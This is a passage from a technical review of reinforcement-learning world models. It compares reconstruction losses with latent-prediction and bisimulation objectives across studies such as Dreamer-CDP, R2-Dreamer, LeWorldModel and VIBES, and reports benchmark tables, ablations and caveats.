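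Dreamer-CDP's score does not differ significantly from DreamerV3's (p = 0.10), and it earned less total reward, so it is fair to say only that Dreamer-CDP matches DreamerV3. The DreamerV3 and DreamerPro figures also come from earlier publications. The ablations are stronger evidence that the new loss matters. Removing it cut the score to 3.2%, and removing the KL terms cut it to 6.3%. Blocking the reward signal from training the world model cut the score only to 12.7%, so most of the useful signal came from predicting embeddings.

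MuDreamer had matched DreamerV3 on Atari games and simulated control tasks, and beaten it with natural video backgrounds. The paper suggests that MuDreamer fell short in Crafter because actions there carry a comparatively weak signal. The earlier decoder-free agents therefore failed because of their particular training signals as well as the missing decoder.

*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) uses a different replacement. It projects the latent state onto the image embedding and computes the correlation between each dimension of the projection and each dimension of the embedding across a batch. The loss pushes the correlations between matching dimensions towards 1, which keeps information about the image, and all the others towards 0, which stops the dimensions from duplicating one another.

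R2-Dreamer was competitive with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, another decoder-free agent, on 20 tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite and 50 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. It clearly beat the baselines on five new tasks with tiny objects, including one with a ball a twelfth of its usual size. It took 4.4 hours to train for a million steps, compared with 7.0 for the researchers' own version of DreamerV3 and 6.6 for the official one.

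The tiny-object tasks also showed a drawback of other decoder-free methods. DreamerPro failed without randomly shifted copies of each image, but adding such shifts to R2-Dreamer made it much worse on these tasks. Morihira and colleagues didn't test moving backgrounds, so their results give little evidence of how R2-Dreamer would handle moving leaves.

### LeWorldModel and the cost of a decoder loss

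Dreamer-type agents learn from rewards as well as images. LeWorldModel trains with only latent prediction and SIGReg, which makes it a cleaner test of a JEPA. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with PLDM, which is a JEPA with VICReg-style penalties, and with DINO-WM, which trains a predictor on frozen DINOv2 features.

On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded 96% of the time, DINO-WM 92% and PLDM 78%. LeWorldModel also did best on Reacher, a two-jointed arm, but DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm. Both baselines beat LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, the simplest task, even though probes recovered the dot's position equally well from LeWorldModel's and PLDM's latents. A linear probe did far worse on DINO-WM's latents, but a small nonlinear probe recovered the position from them almost perfectly.

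Adding a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel lowered its Push-T success from 96.0% to 86.0%. Maes and colleagues suggest that the decoder made the latent encode visual detail that planning doesn't need. This is the most direct comparison available for a reward-free JEPA, but it covers one task and three training seeds, and the results with the decoder varied by about 7.5 points. Other settings mattered at least as much:

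| Change to LeWorldModel | Push-T success |
|---|---|
| None | 96.0% |
| Add a reconstruction loss | 86.0% |
| Use a larger predictor | 86.7% |
| Remove dropout (random deactivation of units in training) | 78.0% |

The planner can also change the comparison. The main results use the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, samples new ones around those, and repeats. LeWorldModel leads PLDM by 18 points with CEM, but by only 4 with Adam, a gradient-based search. Success rates are even harder to compare across papers. For example, the version of LeWorldModel in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* succeeded only 49.3% of the time on a task with the same name.

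### Moving backgrounds

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) is the most informative test of distractors, because it changes the objective while keeping the architecture the same. Its method, VIBES, aims at a *bisimulation*, which groups two histories together only if every action gives them the same distribution of rewards and the same chances of moving to each group. Two histories that differ only in their leaves could then share a group.

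VIBES keeps the variational framework but replaces the likelihood of the frame. At each step it maximises

log [p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / p_adv(sₜ | full history)] + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ),

where s is the latent and r the reward. The dynamics model p sees only the previous latent and action, while a second network, the adversary p_adv, sees the whole history. If the encoder drops something that helps predict the next latent, the adversary can predict better than the dynamics model, and the objective falls. When the adversary is optimal, the first term averages at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the previous latent is as informative as the full history.

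Sufficiency alone doesn't make an encoder discard information, so the pressure to do so has to come from the encoder's fixed noise, which limits how much the latent can hold.

The researchers tested VIBES on control tasks with a moving camera, changing body colours and natural videos playing in the background. The table gives average returns over five seeds.

| Objective | Mean | Ball-in-cup | Cartpole | Cheetah-run | Finger-spin | Reacher-easy | Walker-walk |
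|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 844 | 696 | 489 | 670 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 593 | 658 | 436 | 469 | 925 | 556 |
| Reconstruction, same architecture | 417 | 144 | 543 | 469 | 347 | 360 | 639 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 103 | 339 | 309 | 33 | 332 | 547 |

Replacing the objective with reconstruction lowered scores by 284 points on average, though Cheetah-run barely changed and Walker-walk rose from 574 to 639, an increase within the uncertainty of the runs. Two-thirds of the overall gap remains without the adversary, so much of the benefit comes from dropping reconstruction while keeping reward and latent prediction. Architecture also accounts for part of DreamerV3's low score, since there is also a gap between the two reconstruction models.

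Freed and colleagues don't explain the two exceptions. One possible reason is that the cheetah and the walker fill much of the frame, and their reward depends on their own movement, so a decoder has to represent what determines the reward. In Reacher, the reward depends on a small target that the actions don't move.

When backgrounds stayed fixed during each episode, the advantage disappeared. VIBES scored 562 on lifting a cube and 757 on turning a tap, while DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851, and neither difference was significant. VIBES used 3.3 million parameters and DreamerV3 used 10.5 million. In the lifting task, 41% of a DreamerV3 latent's nearest neighbours came from the same background scene, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% by chance. DreamerV3's latent space was therefore organised largely by scenery, but the agent still controlled the arm about as well as VIBES did.

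VIBES learns only what one reward function requires, so its representation has to be trained again when the reward changes.

### Reconstruction and semantic latents for robot video

A video world model for robots can also use a pretrained encoder. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of dynamics model on the Bridge V2 robot recordings with each of six frozen encoders. Three came from autoencoders (a VAE, VA-VAE and Cosmos), and three were *semantic* encoders, whose training rewards features that describe content. Of these, V-JEPA 2.1 learned by latent prediction, Web-DINO by matching different views of the same image, and SigLIP 2 by matching images with text.

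Policy success in the table is the rate at which a robot controller completed tasks inside the generated video, as judged by two vision-language models. Planning error measures how badly a search recovered the actions that led to a real outcome four steps later. Action recovery is the correlation between the true actions and those a small network inferred from the encoder's latents. Lower is better for planning error and FID.

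| Latent | Policy success | Planning error | Action recovery | FID, small model | FID, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 16.9% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 17.4 | 5.4 |
| VA-VAE | 17.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 15.5 | not reported |
| Cosmos | 24.4% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 34.4% | 0.42 | 0.83 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Web-DINO | 21.2% | 0.47 | 0.82 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.5% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

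The semantic encoders did better than the autoencoders on planning and action recovery. As a group, they also had higher policy success, although Web-DINO scored below Cosmos. The autoencoders had better picture quality mainly with the large dynamics model, where the VAE had the best FID and video-quality scores. With the small model, the semantic encoders were ahead on most visual measures too. The large model also narrowed the gap in policy success, but the VAE and Cosmos still had higher one-step planning errors than every semantic encoder.

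Even with better judges, the policy measure would give the highest score to a world model that rendered every attempt as a success. Comparing success rates in the world model with the same controllers' success rates on real robots would expose such a model. Planning error and action recovery don't have this problem, so they are better evidence here. The encoders differ in training data and latent size as well as training objective, so the study supports semantic encoders more firmly than it supports latent prediction itself.

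The same study illustrates why a latent that is good for classification may be poor for control, because a controller has to know where an object is, while a classifier should give the same answer wherever it is. When Nilaksh and colleagues trained classifiers on the generated latents to tell successful from failed episodes, SigLIP 2 was best, with 82.3% accuracy against 78.9% for V-JEPA 2.1. But V-JEPA 2.1 did better than SigLIP 2 at recovering actions from generated latents, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.70. In the decoded videos, models with reconstruction latents invented or altered objects, while those with semantic latents got the task right but the geometry wrong, such as leaving a drawer less open than it should be.

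*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tests the same predictor and planner with four video encoders, V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoPrism (trained with contrastive and masked prediction) and VideoMAEv2 (trained to reconstruct pixels). Planning almost always succeeded with both V-JEPA encoders and failed in most episodes with the other two. Different teams trained these public models on different data, so the training objective isn't the only possible cause.

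The October 2026 comparison at equal reconstruction quality in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* controls more of this, because every version starts from the same autoencoder. Its results are averages over three training seeds. Latent prediction gave an FID of 8.3 and pixel prediction 9.3, and the corresponding video-quality scores were 22.7 and 23.2. The differences are much smaller than those between the public encoders, which suggests that a good part of the larger gap comes from something other than the prediction target. (The two studies also measure different things, planning in one and picture quality in the other.)

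### Planning regret and the size of the latent

In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect the training loss to planning. For each action, they define a matrix that records how often one observation follows another, adjusted for how common each is. They prove that training a JEPA with a penalty that pushes apart the latents of unrelated observations amounts to approximating this matrix with as many components as the latent has dimensions.

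If the matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, a perfectly trained JEPA with k dimensions leaves an error of

R = σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

*Planning regret* is the probability of reaching the goal with the best plan minus the probability with the chosen plan. For a single step it is at most 2c√R, where c depends on how common the start and goal observations are and equals 1 if all observations are equally common. Suppose c is 1 and the singular values are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With two dimensions, R is 0.26 and the bound is about 1.02, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. With three dimensions, R is 0.01 and the bound is 0.2.

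Training on limited data adds a second error, whose bound grows with k. A small latent needs less training data but may lose information about the effects of actions. Cui and colleagues treat pixel prediction as the extreme case, which loses no information but has the largest potential error from limited data. This formalizes the claim that predicting every leaf has a drawback.

The multi-step result is much weaker. It multiplies the bound by the number of steps T and assumes that each observation and action determine the next observation. Under that assumption, every nonzero singular value equals 1, so a latent with fewer dimensions than there are possible next observations has R of at least 1, and the bound is at least 2T. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for compressed latents in long plans, the case designers care about most. An upper bound for one method also can't prove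 that another method does worse.

The experiments support the trade-off more directly. Cui and colleagues built a task in which a point must reach a target and the observations mix useful features with irrelevant and random ones. Latent and pixel-style prediction did about equally well on short tasks with little noise. When the task needed about 25 planning steps, success fell substantially more with pixel-style prediction than with latent prediction as the noise increased.

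They also enlarged the latent of DINO-WM on Push-T by combining features from two depths of the encoder. For goals 50 steps away, the best combination raised the success rate from 24.7% to 33.3%. Duplicating the final layer, which adds width but no information, gave 23.3%, so the gain came from the added information. In LeWorldModel, performance improved up to about 184 dimensions and then levelled off, without the decline that a large sample error would cause.

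### Where reconstruction keeps up

Reconstruction seems to work well when the things that determine success take up a large share of the image, or when the model has capacity to spare. The first condition would explain why it did well on Walker-walk and badly on Reacher. The second fits the results on fixed-background robot tasks, where a DreamerV3 with 0.7 million parameters scored 105 on turning the tap and one with 10.5 million scored 851. It also fits the VAE's improvement with a larger dynamics model. Enlarging the model is therefore sometimes an alternative to changing the loss, though it may take more compute.

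Many of the agents that do well without a decoder also learn from rewards, which help them identify what to keep. Dreamer-CDP's ablation suggests that learning from rewards isn't essential in Crafter. LeWorldModel works without rewards on plain backgrounds, but its success fell sharply when Karmann and colleagues added a wood texture. The VIBES results may therefore not apply to problems without reward labels.

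A small experiment can test both conditions for a particular robot. It would compare one architecture trained with and without the reconstruction loss, at two model sizes, on recordings with the backgrounds the robot will meet. If the reconstruction loss hurts performance only at the smaller size, limited capacity is the likely cause. If it hurts at both sizes, the noise model or the loss is a more likely cause.
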